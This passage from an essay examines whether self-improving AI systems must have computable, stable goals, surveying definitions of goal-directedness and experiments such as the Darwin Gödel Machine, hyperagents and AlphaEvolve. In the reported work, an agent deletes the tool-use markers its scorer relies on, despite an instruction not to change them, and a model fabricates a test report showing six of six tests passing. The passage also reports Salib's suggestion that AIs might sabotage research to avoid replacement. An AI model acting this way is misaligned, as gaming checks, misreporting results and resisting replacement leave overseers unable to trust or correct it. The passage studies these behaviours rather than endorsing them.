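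One philosopher argues that a general AI could rationally give up any final goal its designers had chosen. Because a general intelligence would understand the world, including itself and the nature of goals, it would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would find that no value supports this and adopt a goal it considered valid. The philosopher calls this full autonomy, in Kant's sense of giving oneself the law, and contrasts it with the weaker autonomy of a self-driving car that picks its own route to a destination someone else set.

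Knowing that a goal lacks support doesn't necessarily lead a system to abandon it. An AI that makes paperclips might understand every argument against making them and predict exactly which ones would persuade a philosopher. If it chooses actions only by how many paperclips they will produce, it will keep making paperclips.

The argument works better for an AI that chooses its actions by its beliefs about what is worthwhile. Such an AI might well change its aims as it learned more, and the results could greatly surprise its designers. This raises Petersen's version of Hume's dilemma again, because the AI may have changed its goal or may only have learned how to pursue a constant goal of doing what is worthwhile.

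### An AI that would rather not improve

If an AI wants to keep its goal but can't make sure that a successor will share it, it may prefer to stay as it is. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), because people's reasons for fearing an AI more capable than themselves apply equally to an AI considering building one more capable than itself.

Copying an AI's goal into a more capable successor may not help. If the goal counts only the paperclips that the AI makes itself, the successor becomes a rival for the same steel. Training both on the same reward signal may not help either, because a system can learn a different goal from the one its reward measures. Salib imagines a first AI that was rewarded in training for making paperclips but learned to value bending metal. The second discovers that casting is quicker, and learns to value casting. It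 is better at making paperclips, but a disaster for the first AI's goal of bending metal.

Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Salib adds that learned goals are spread across billions of parameters in a form that nobody can read, so an AI couldn't copy its real goal into its successor. Omohundro's system would solve this by making its goal explicit, but the AI Salib describes has no method for doing so.

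Salib expects an AI to recognise this danger before it can improve itself. To recognise the danger, the AI only needs to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must also have expertise in machine learning. Making sure that a successor shares its goals is harder still, because most ways of building a capable system don't ensure this. Salib therefore predicts that progress will pause at around human level, "at least if AIs have their way", while AIs work on the problem. He also suggests that they might sabotage human research to stop people from building their replacements.

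The economist Joshua Gans had already reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. He assumed that an AI could improve itself only by building narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it could not make them share its goals. Salib reports that a 2017 review found these assumptions highly debatable, and he tries to do without them.

One objection to Salib's argument is that fear of a successor isn't always a decisive reason against building one. Suppose the first AI expects to bend 100 tonnes of metal if it stays as it is, while a successor would bend 1,000 tonnes if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance of a shared goal is above 10%. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. If that lowers what the first AI can expect to bend on its own to 20 tonnes, the threshold falls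 to 2%.

Some improvements also carry much less risk than training a new system. An AI could speed up its code and prove that every answer stays the same. Salib discusses faster hardware as a fairly safe option, though he thinks running much faster might give a system new priorities. He sets aside narrow tools that people use to improve AI, which don't count as self-improving in his sense because they don't represent their own goals. They would still count under the broad definition, and his argument is no reason to expect them to stop.

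Salib's argument also applies only to an AI that cares what happens after it is replaced. A chess program that cares only about winning the current game loses nothing if a different program plays the next one. This is a problem for the argument from volition, which infers that a system has goals because it improves itself. If Salib is even partly right, the systems with the strongest goals for the future have the most reason to hesitate before rewriting themselves, and a system with no such goals has no reason to hesitate.

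## What must "goal" mean for the claim to be true and informative?

A rewrite can damage a system's goal only if the system had one, and researchers have no agreed test for whether it did. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure what an AI system aims at, or to show that it aims at nothing. Until then, the paper uses the words in their everyday sense, as when an AI agent books the wrong flight and the person running it asks what it was trying to do.

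In everyday use, though, "goal" is a loose term. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a small business may have the goal of staying solvent, and an artist the goal of making a "good" work. A field of research may have a goal that nobody set but that observers infer from what its members have done. An accountant can calculate whether the business is solvent, but nobody has a formula for whether the artist's work is good.

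The argument from volition succeeds only if "goal" means something that self-improving AIs must have, and its conclusion is informative only if some possible system lacks goals in that sense. Researchers use the word in at least five senses, and a simple thermostat has goals in some of them but not in others.

### A function that fits the behaviour

In the widest sense, a system's goal is any function that its behaviour maximises. Dewey's construction gives such a function for every program that always chooses an action, so even a thermostat has a goal, and a faulty program's behaviour maximises its goal function despite the fault.

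MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that any measure of goals must avoid this trivial result. They do this by choosing which outcomes the function may score and excluding the system's own actions. A language model's actions are the words it writes, so scoring those words would reveal little about its goals. Another way to avoid the trivial result is to penalise complicated functions.

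These restrictions make the word "goal" informative, but they also remove the guarantee of a computable goal. If the function may score only outcomes, some programs have no goal, and a perfectly consistent shopper can have a goal that no program can compute.

### A target that the program reads

A narrower definition counts something as a goal only if the system stores it and its decision process reads it. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* calls this kind of utility function prescriptive, because somebody gives it to the AI in a program. A descriptive one only summarises preferences the AI already has. The simple thermostat has no stored goal, but the one that reads a formula for bad minutes does. An engineer can replace a stored goal without changing anything else. For example, a delivery drone given new coordinates flies just as well to the new address.

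Armstrong adds that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans don't fit the model of a clear, separate utility function. The definition misses systems like AlphaGo's policy network, the part that suggests moves. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that this network plays Go at a high level even without searching ahead. It turns a board position into a move using a long list of numbers that look arbitrary. None of those numbers specifies winning as the aim, but "it wants to win" is by far the shortest description of what the network does.

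The definition can mislead even when the system stores a target. If a programming error makes the predicting thermostat choose the action with the most bad minutes, it will still use the formula at every decision, but it will make every night worse. An engineer has to examine both the formula and how the program uses it to find out what the thermostat aims at.

In a neural network, researchers would first have to find the target. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss classifiers that Xu and Rivera trained to recognise goal-directed networks from their internal activity. Xu and Rivera used networks trained with sparse feedback as their goal-directed examples, so the classifiers have to generalise from networks that the researchers already count as goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how such a classifier could distinguish one goal from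 a slightly more specific one, such as winning a tennis match from winning it within a time limit.

That is a serious problem for networks, but a program with a readable formula either includes the time limit or doesn't. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines evidence from inside a model with evidence from its behaviour, since a system with the wrong aims may behave well as long as doing so serves those aims.

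### Where the system ends up

Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting points, whether or not it stores a target. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals.

The simple thermostat passes this test, at least in winter, because the room ends up at about 20 °C whether it starts at 5 or 15 °C. But a marble in a bowl also passes, since it comes to rest at the bottom wherever it is released. The test would also make death a human goal, because all lives end in it however they begin, though few people aim at it.

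The test can also miss a goal, because a system may never achieve its goal. Armstrong allows that an intelligent machine could have the goal of disproving a basic law of logic, and no starting point leads to that outcome. Passing the test is better treated as evidence of a goal than as the definition of one. If a robot still produces ice cream after a power cut and a milk shortage, the ice cream is hard to dismiss as a coincidence.

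The word "similar" also causes trouble. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. An experimenter could replace the cheese with cream cheese, move it to another maze, or delay when the mouse can eat it. Each experiment rules out some descriptions of the goal, but a more detailed, untested description always remains.

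### The goal that predicts best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever this predicts it well, an approach he called the intentional stance. It works poorly for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, and Newton's laws do. Dennett thought the thermostat was the simplest device the stance could apply to. "Start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of a thermostat.

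*Math for AI safety* considers the stance increasingly useful for AI agents. Some people object that software can't have goals and that only its human operator has them. The paper's counterexample is the July 2026 attack on the website Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site. That goal came from another AI agent, not from a person.

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and considers two kinds of explanation, each with a starting probability of 1/2. A "device" follows a table that gives its next move for each combination of its last move and what is in front of it. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The observer calculates how probable the triangle's moves are under each kind of explanation, then uses Bayes'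 rule to update the starting probabilities.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was much more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was more than 900 times as probable. The agent explanation was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because even a clumsy route was hard to explain without the goal. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, though someone might have said it wanted to avoid walls.

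In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation was better than the agent explanation unless the observer allowed agents to switch goals. So an observer who assumes that goals are stable can mistake a system whose goal has changed for one that never had a goal.

The result depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who could easily calculate what AlphaGo's numbers will produce would not need the idea that it wants to win. The result also depends on which rival explanations are allowed. If any program can count as a device, then some devices are planners, and treating a system as a device adds at most a fixed amount to the length of its description.

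### Scoring a two-way choice

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett, but they measure how goal-directed a system is instead of sorting systems into two groups. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or its right, each with probability 1/2, and moves left or right.

The measure compares two predictions of the mouse's choices. The first is a coin toss, which gives each direction a probability of 1/2. The second is the goal hypothesis, that the mouse cares about the cheese and moves towards it with some probability q. A prediction's accuracy is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice the mouse made. The measure takes the accuracy of the goal hypothesis with the q that predicts best, and subtracts the accuracy of the coin toss, which is ln(1/2) ≈ −0.693. The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

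If the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability p, the best q is p itself. The score is therefore

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

This matches the paper's general definition. For each level of expected utility the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, then choose whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse's behavior. With two actions and a utility that depends only on getting the cheese, there is one such policy for each q from 0 to 1.

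| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Accuracy of the best goal-based prediction | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0.69 |
| Nine times in ten | −0.325 | 0.37 |
| Eight times in ten | −0.500 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | −0.693 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | 0.69 |

A score of 0.69 means that each choice is twice as probable under the goal hypothesis as under the coin. A record of ten such choices is about 1,000 times as probable. With nine choices towards the cheese and one away, the factor is only about 40.

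In the last row, a mouse that always avoids cheese gets the top score for cheese, which looks odd. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the measure shows how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and avoiding the cheese every time is unlikely to happen by accident. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this can put a minus sign on scores for doing worse than chance.

The score also depends on which goal the experimenter tests. A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 for the goal of finding the cheese but 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. A low score may just mean that nobody has tried the right goal.

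Easy goals are also hard to detect. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a windy grid to reach a goal region beside a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the region was one square and 16.8 when it was three, because more policies do well at an easier goal. When MacDermott and colleagues instead searched by computer for a utility function that fitted the behaviour, the score stayed above 30. The agent always went for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the one it was optimising.

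Rajcic and Søgaard extend cases like these. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than one that wanders at random. If a black hole in the maze swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, nobody can tell whether the mouse was aiming for it. With two mice, one that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing, and the time needed to work out the best strategies can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that a measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

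The mazes are not a strong objection to the measure, which MacDermott and colleagues present as a measure of evidence. A maze without cheese provides no evidence of a goal, so a score of 0 is correct. The conclusion may still be right, but a measure can be relative to a model without being arbitrary. Two experimenters who choose the same variables and candidate goals will get the same score for the same mouse.

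A more practical weakness is that the score describes behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. A goal that predicts the system's behaviour well in training may match it only by chance and fail to predict it elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing how the behaviour responds to changes might separate true goals from spurious ones.

### What the system would adapt to keep

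*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects. The agent's goal is whatever it adapts to keep achieving. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the definition with a mouse on ice, which moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it chooses left, 30%. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, choosing left gives it the 70% chance. If the mouse switches to left once it has learned about the change, it was choosing its direction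 to get the cheese.

The simple thermostat fails this test, because it would behave the same way if the heater started cooling the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cools, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The finished policy no longer adapts, but training would have produced a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently.

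This meaning suits self-improving systems best of the five. A program that keeps whichever changes bring better results would keep different changes if its actions had different effects. The program and its improvement process together therefore have a goal, even if the program alone has none. The claim is also informative because it could be false. For example, a code-tidying tool with fixed rules improves its own code without responding to results, though few people would call it an AI.

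The test can reveal aims that nobody intended. Suppose a news site trains its recommender to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users, built from past users' data. If people's opinions responded differently to what they read, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as the recommender influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

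Their definition has problems of its own. Under it, a frozen chess program that beats every human has no goal. Yet a population of bacteria seems to have one, because it would evolve differently if a hospital changed its antibiotic. The choice of variables matters here too. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, the method will identify the mouse's position as its goal. And when a person and a robot share the same goal, the method treats them as a single agent.

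MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton's method requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule for where the cheese appears. The same mouse counts as an agent in a model with these labels but not in an equivalent model without them. Their own measure gives the same score in both models, but unlike Kenton's method, it doesn't test what happens when the world changes.

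### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Every test based on behaviour has to separate a system's goals from how well it pursues them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person's behaviour using a reward function, which gives the person's preferences, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

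Suppose Ann loses a chess game to her nephew. All of these pairs produce the same moves:

| What Ann wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | She looks ahead, but makes mistakes |
| To lose | She does what someone with the opposite wish would do, mistakes included |
| Nothing | She makes these moves whatever she wants |
| To make exactly these moves | She takes the option she likes most at each turn |
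| To avoid exactly these moves | She takes the option she likes least at each turn |

More games won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Ann would do in every situation, and the pairs still fit her behaviour. This matters for a machine meant to help her, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

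Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Given any pair that fits Ann's policy, a few extra lines of code can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function, and a few more can turn the policy into any of the last three rows. So those rows are never much more complicated than the simplest pair that fits. The second row is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses both parts.

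The natural explanation in the first row, however, probably needs more information than the policy contains, because it has to specify which of Ann's moves were mistakes and how large each one was. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay. A full account would have to explain why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

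The result depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Somebody could invent a language in which the natural pair has a one-character name and every other pair takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and claim their result only for "reasonable" languages, in which the steps above take short programs. But the inventor of the special language would already have to know the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the natural pair is complex. Even if it were as simple as the others, though, the pairs would only tie on simplicity.

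A stronger reply is that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about preferences and rationality that they couldn't have learned from observation alone. The two researchers call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones will be enough to infer the rest from data.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure makes such an assumption. It allows only planners that are as random as possible for a given level of success, which excludes most of the strange pairs but not the reversed one. The mouse that never finds the cheese therefore scores 0.69, and someone has to decide whether to add the minus sign.

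Engineers may also be able to read an AI's code. If its decision process uses a stored formula, they have evidence Ann's opponents don't have. This helps only with goals the system stores, and engineers still have to work out whether the program tries to raise or lower the formula's value.

Self-improvement gives us further evidence of Ann's goal only if we assume that it changed her planner and left her goal alone. Under that assumption, the pairs lead to different predictions. As her planner improves, Ann will start winning if she wanted to win, and will lose faster if she wanted to lose. Without the assumption, a sceptic can treat Ann's whole history, including her improvement, as one longer policy and apply the theorem to that. In the case of a self-improving AI, the assumption is the claim in dispute.

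### The five meanings and the four claims

Some recent tests treat these questions separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. On its scale for purpose, a purely reactive system with no representation of a goal is at level 0. A system that can restate a goal but is easily redirected is at level 1, and one that keeps its goal despite distractions is at level 3.

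The test has a separate scale for volition, based on how proactively a system behaves. In principle, a system could score high for volition but low for purpose, by starting many things on its own and abandoning each for the next. The argument from volition rules this out without evidence from any system.

The next table shows whether each of the proponent's four claims must hold for a self-improving AI. "No" means there is a counterexample, and "factual" means only tests of real systems could settle the matter.

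| Meaning of "goal" | It has goals | They are computable | They are explicit | They are stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any function the behaviour maximises | True by definition: Dewey's function fits any program that always chooses an action | True by definition: running the program is enough to compute that function | No: the self-tuning thermostat stores no such function | True by definition: the function also covers the rewrites, so it never changes |
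| A stored target that the decision process reads | No: a program can improve because people keep its better copies, without storing a target | No: a program can store "someone presses the button one day" | True by definition: an unstored goal doesn't count | No: one thermostat widened its own comfort band |
| A similar outcome from very different starting points | Factual: start the system in many ways and compare the results | Factual: it depends on whether a program can recognise the outcome | No: a thermostat can reach the same temperature without a description of comfort | Factual: later versions may end up somewhere else |
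| The assumption of purpose that best predicts behaviour | Factual: compare it with predictions that assume no purpose | Factual: predicting which actions serve a goal can be easier than computing the goal | No: a network can play to win without storing that aim | Factual: compare a fixed goal with one that switches |
| What the system would adapt its policy to keep achieving | Factual: change what its actions do and see whether it adapts | Factual: adapting to some changes doesn't show that a program could score every outcome | No: bacteria adapt to new drugs without storing a target | Factual: repeat the test after each rewrite |

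The proponent concluded that a self-improving AI has computable goals "by definition". That is correct if a goal is any function that fits the behaviour, but then every program that always chooses an action has computable goals, whether or not it improves. If a goal is a stored target, the conclusion is false as a general claim, though it may be true of a particular machine. Under the other three meanings, whether the conclusion is true is a question of fact, and a self-improving AI is most likely to have a goal in the sense of something it would adapt to keep achieving.

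However, the proponent's prediction that an AI will settle on a particular set of goals requires goals to be stored targets, because the AI has to consult them when it considers a change. The argument seems both certain and predictive only because it uses "goal" in a different sense for each.

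## Where are the goals in the self-improving systems built so far?

Since 2025, several research groups have built programs that rewrite parts of themselves and keep the versions that do well on a test. In most of these systems, a large language model writes the new code and ordinary software controls what happens to it. The system's goal, if it has one, could be in the model, in the software around it, or in the minds of the people who chose the test.

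### An agent that edits its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was useful before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model whose parameters never change and a small Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

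1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent attempted, and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic tests, scores the child. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

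A new agent doesn't have to outscore its parent to be kept. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, and another 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran the final SWE-bench agent with different language models to see whether its new features helped only with the model it had evolved with.

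| Benchmark and language model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used during the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used during the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The new features were sensible. The first agent could only overwrite whole files, and its descendants learned to replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. Later systems have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one that reached 78.3% on a 60-task part of SWE-bench and 93.3% on Polyglot, but that system used a newer language model, so its higher scores don't show that its method of self-improvement is better.

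The Darwin Gödel Machine measures improvement with a benchmark. The benchmark, the rules for the archive and the rules for picking parents are all outside the code that the agents edit. The aim also appears in the prompt for step 2, which *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints, as a request for one detailed plan that would "improve the agent's coding ability". This is an explicit goal, because the model reads it when choosing what to change. But people wrote it in English, the agents can't edit it, and the system uses only the benchmark to calculate whether a child is better.

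### A perfect score for removing the markers

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same loop to fix a fault in the language model. When a task's log grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool's output without running the tool. In one case it invented a full test report showing six out of six tests passing.

To detect this, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it actually used a tool. The scorer searched the model's own text for those markers, because their presence there meant the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding imitation and, once it had done so, up to 1 more for using tools in every call. Its final score was the average over three tasks.

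After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another had scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without fixing the fault. Despite an instruction not to change the markers, it had removed the code that wrote them, so the scorer had none to detect.

The scorer, which the researchers had hidden from the agents, worked exactly as before, but it relied on a log that the agents' code produced. Hiding the scorer helped, because the agents cheated in this way more often when they could read the checking code. Everitt and colleagues' chess agent could likewise keep its goal and tamper with the program that sent its rewards.

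The experiment is good evidence that the loop keeps whatever raises the score, but weak evidence about what the model was trying to do. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a "structured format", and a programmer tidying up a log might write the same thing. The loop would have kept the edit whether the model was cheating, tidying or guessing. The experiment also shows how easily people can replace the loop's goal, since changing the scorer led the loop to produce changes to the logs instead of better editing tools.

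### Evaluation functions that users write

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs that solve a problem its user has set. It keeps a population of programs, has language models alter the promising ones, and scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the scoring function, and according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve can't modify it.

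People use AlphaEvolve to study how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. A user could write a function that takes a list of positions, checks that every ball touches the central one and that no two overlap, and returns the number of balls. This goal is explicit and computable enough to satisfy a proponent of the argument from volition, but it belongs to the user.

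A function like this rewards only what its author thought to check. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes "meaningless progress", in which a program gets a falsely high score by returning an unexpected type of data.

The gap between the real goal and the scored one is subtler when the real goal covers infinitely many cases. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for a formula in algebraic geometry that measures progress in a procedure for simplifying singularities (points where a curve or surface is not smooth). A mathematician wants a formula that works for every singularity of the relevant kind. The scoring function tested each candidate on a finite list, so even a perfect score did not prove that the formula always works. AlphaEvolve was optimizing a computable substitute for the mathematician's goal, and people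 had to judge how good the substitute was.

AlphaEvolve improves solutions, not itself, so it counts as part of a self-improving system only when its results are used to build AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that AI developers already use algorithms and low-level code from evolutionary systems in this way.

*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) presents SAGA, a system that writes its own scoring functions. People give it a scientific goal in words. A planner turns the goal into objectives that a program can compute, a second component writes code that scores candidates against them, and a third searches for candidates with high scores. An analyser then examines the results, and the planner revises the objectives.

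Suppose the goal is a new antibiotic. The planner might start with "kills bacteria", find that the best candidates would also poison the patient, and add a penalty for toxicity. The formula is explicit and computable in every round, but it changes between rounds. The goal that stays the same is an English phrase with no formula. This resembles Petersen's account of reasoning from a vague aim to a definite one, and it conflicts with the proponent's prediction that feedback would anchor an AI to one set of computable goals.

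### Systems that edit how they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to change next. The 2026 successor by Zhang and colleagues lets the system edit that procedure too. Its "hyperagent" is a single program with two parts, one that does the task and one that modifies both parts.

The modifying part starts with almost no statement of a goal. Its prompt is an instruction to modify any part of the code in a given folder, with no mention of improvement. The modifying part also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left.

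Within a few dozen rounds, hyperagents were writing down their own aims. In one run, the tasks were to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper and to design rewards for training a walking robot. The hyperagent added a memory file to its code, and later versions read that file before changing themselves. After a bad result in round 66, it recorded a plan for the next version that set a target of "62-64% accuracy with 55-65% reject rate".

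This is the closest these experiments come to what Omohundro predicted. Nobody told the system to state its aim, but it stored a numerical one where its later versions would use it. The stored aim differed slightly from the evaluator's standard, which was accuracy on this task alone. Version 55 had the highest accuracy, at 63%. In its memory file, the system called that version "too harsh" and praised version 64, which had 61%, for its better balance between accepting and rejecting.

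Omohundro's explanation doesn't fit very well, though. He expected a system to write down the goal it already had, to protect it from later rewrites. The hyperagent seems to have inferred a target from its test results, and it replaced that target as new results came in. Balance may also have been only a means to accuracy. The language model had learned from a lot of text by engineers, who routinely write down targets, so it may have been copying them.

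The skill of improving could be separated from the goal. Zhang and colleagues froze the part that makes modifications in hyperagents that had evolved on papers and robots, then gave it the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds it produced graders with a median accuracy of 63%, while the original version of that part typically stayed at 0%. Some of the gain came from fixing the format of the answers, since the first grader scored 0 because it didn't use the required one. Habits such as keeping records carried over to the new task, where the new evaluator determined what they were used for.

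The researchers also tried letting the system edit the rule for choosing parents. Their own rule gives each agent a weight by multiplying two numbers. The first rises with the agent's score and equals 0.5 for an agent that matches the average of the best three. The second is 1/(1 + n), where n is the agent's number of working offspring. An agent at that average has a weight of 0.5 if it has no offspring and 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1 if it has four. If the average is 50%, an agent that scores 20% and has no offspring still has a weight of about 0.05.

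When hyperagents started from random selection and could rewrite it, every run came up with a version of a well-known rule that balances choosing high-scoring options against trying rarely used ones. The average test score was 0.43 with random selection, 0.49 with the rules the hyperagents wrote and 0.53 with the researchers' rule. With five runs each, these differences could be due to chance.

Even then, the hyperagents couldn't edit the evaluator, the task data or the language model. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed partly to prevent cheating, and they say every implemented system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective.

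### Letting the test evolve

A system that can change its own test may raise its score just by making the test easier, as the thermostat did when it widened its comfort band. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this while still letting the test change. The system evolves both the agents that do a task and the evaluators that grade them.

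For example, no benchmark can measure the quality of a newly written scientific paper, so an AI reviewer grades the papers that AI writers produce. The search runs in stages, and one reviewer does all the grading within a stage while rival reviewers evolve. At the end of the stage, a rival replaces it only if the rival does better on a fixed set of papers that human reviewers have already accepted or rejected. If one does, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because grades from different reviewers aren't comparable.

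The check on reviewers can replace a reviewer with a worse one because it relies on estimates of their accuracy. If each estimate can be off by 2 percentage points, the winner could be up to 4 points less accurate than the reviewer it replaces.

On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, adding an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests raised the share of unseen tasks solved from 75.0% to 82.1%. In paper writing, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers, up from 21.8%. The second result is harder to interpret because scientists might not share the AI reviewers' preferences.

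The writers' standard was therefore explicit at every stage, although it changed between stages, and it was tied to human decisions. Iacob and colleagues sometimes also shifted the standard slightly by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. They did this to correct reviewers that were too lenient towards AI, and they kept the human labels in the test.

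*VeriEvolve* (2026) surveys this and similar work, including agents that write new mathematical problems for themselves but rely on a fixed program to check the proofs. In every case it found, something external still validates the improved evaluator, whether a benchmark, a proof checker, known answers or human judgement. The limit that Moser and colleagues proved for automated gates still applies to all of these systems, because their proof covers any objective that ranks some program's behaviour above another's.

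### Research loops with people in them

The largest self-improvement loops are the AI companies, which use their models to help build the next ones. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a post about how its researchers use AI agents. The company announced that it had reached its target of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

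These claims rest on OpenAI's own measurements, and they don't show who decides what the work is for. An agent can do most of the work on a project whose purpose somebody else chose. eWeek notes that another of the company's figures, 3.1 workdays, measures how much work agents receive, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI writes that "people still set our research priorities", and that they also judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. If so, the standard of improvement in the company's loop is partly its explicit benchmarks and partly its employees' judgement, which nobody has written down as a program. The proponent reasoned that an AI's goals must be computable because the AI is a computation, but this reasoning doesn't cover a standard that people apply from outside. It would apply if models took over the judging, and *Recursive Self-Improvement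 in AI* recommends watching for that instead of benchmark scores.

### Do the language models have consistent preferences?

Even if people choose the tests, the language models inside these loops might have goals of their own. The models write the code changes, so such goals could influence what the loops produce.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for goals in the choices that models say they would make. They asked models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios, then tested whether one utility function could account for the answers. Any three outcomes form three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of answers, and two of the eight are loops like the traveller's preferences among three cities. A model that answered at random would do badly on this test, because it would produce a loop for about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes.

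The researchers found that models' preferences fit a consistent utility function, and that more capable models have more consistent preferences. They concluded that models develop value systems that no one programmed.

This is mainly evidence that the models have goals, in the sense that assuming a purpose helps predict their answers. It is weak evidence about whether those goals are computable, because a table of numbers can fit any finite set of answers that contains no loops. It also doesn't show that the goals are explicit. The researchers calculated the utilities from outside, and a good fit doesn't show that the model uses anything like them when it answers.

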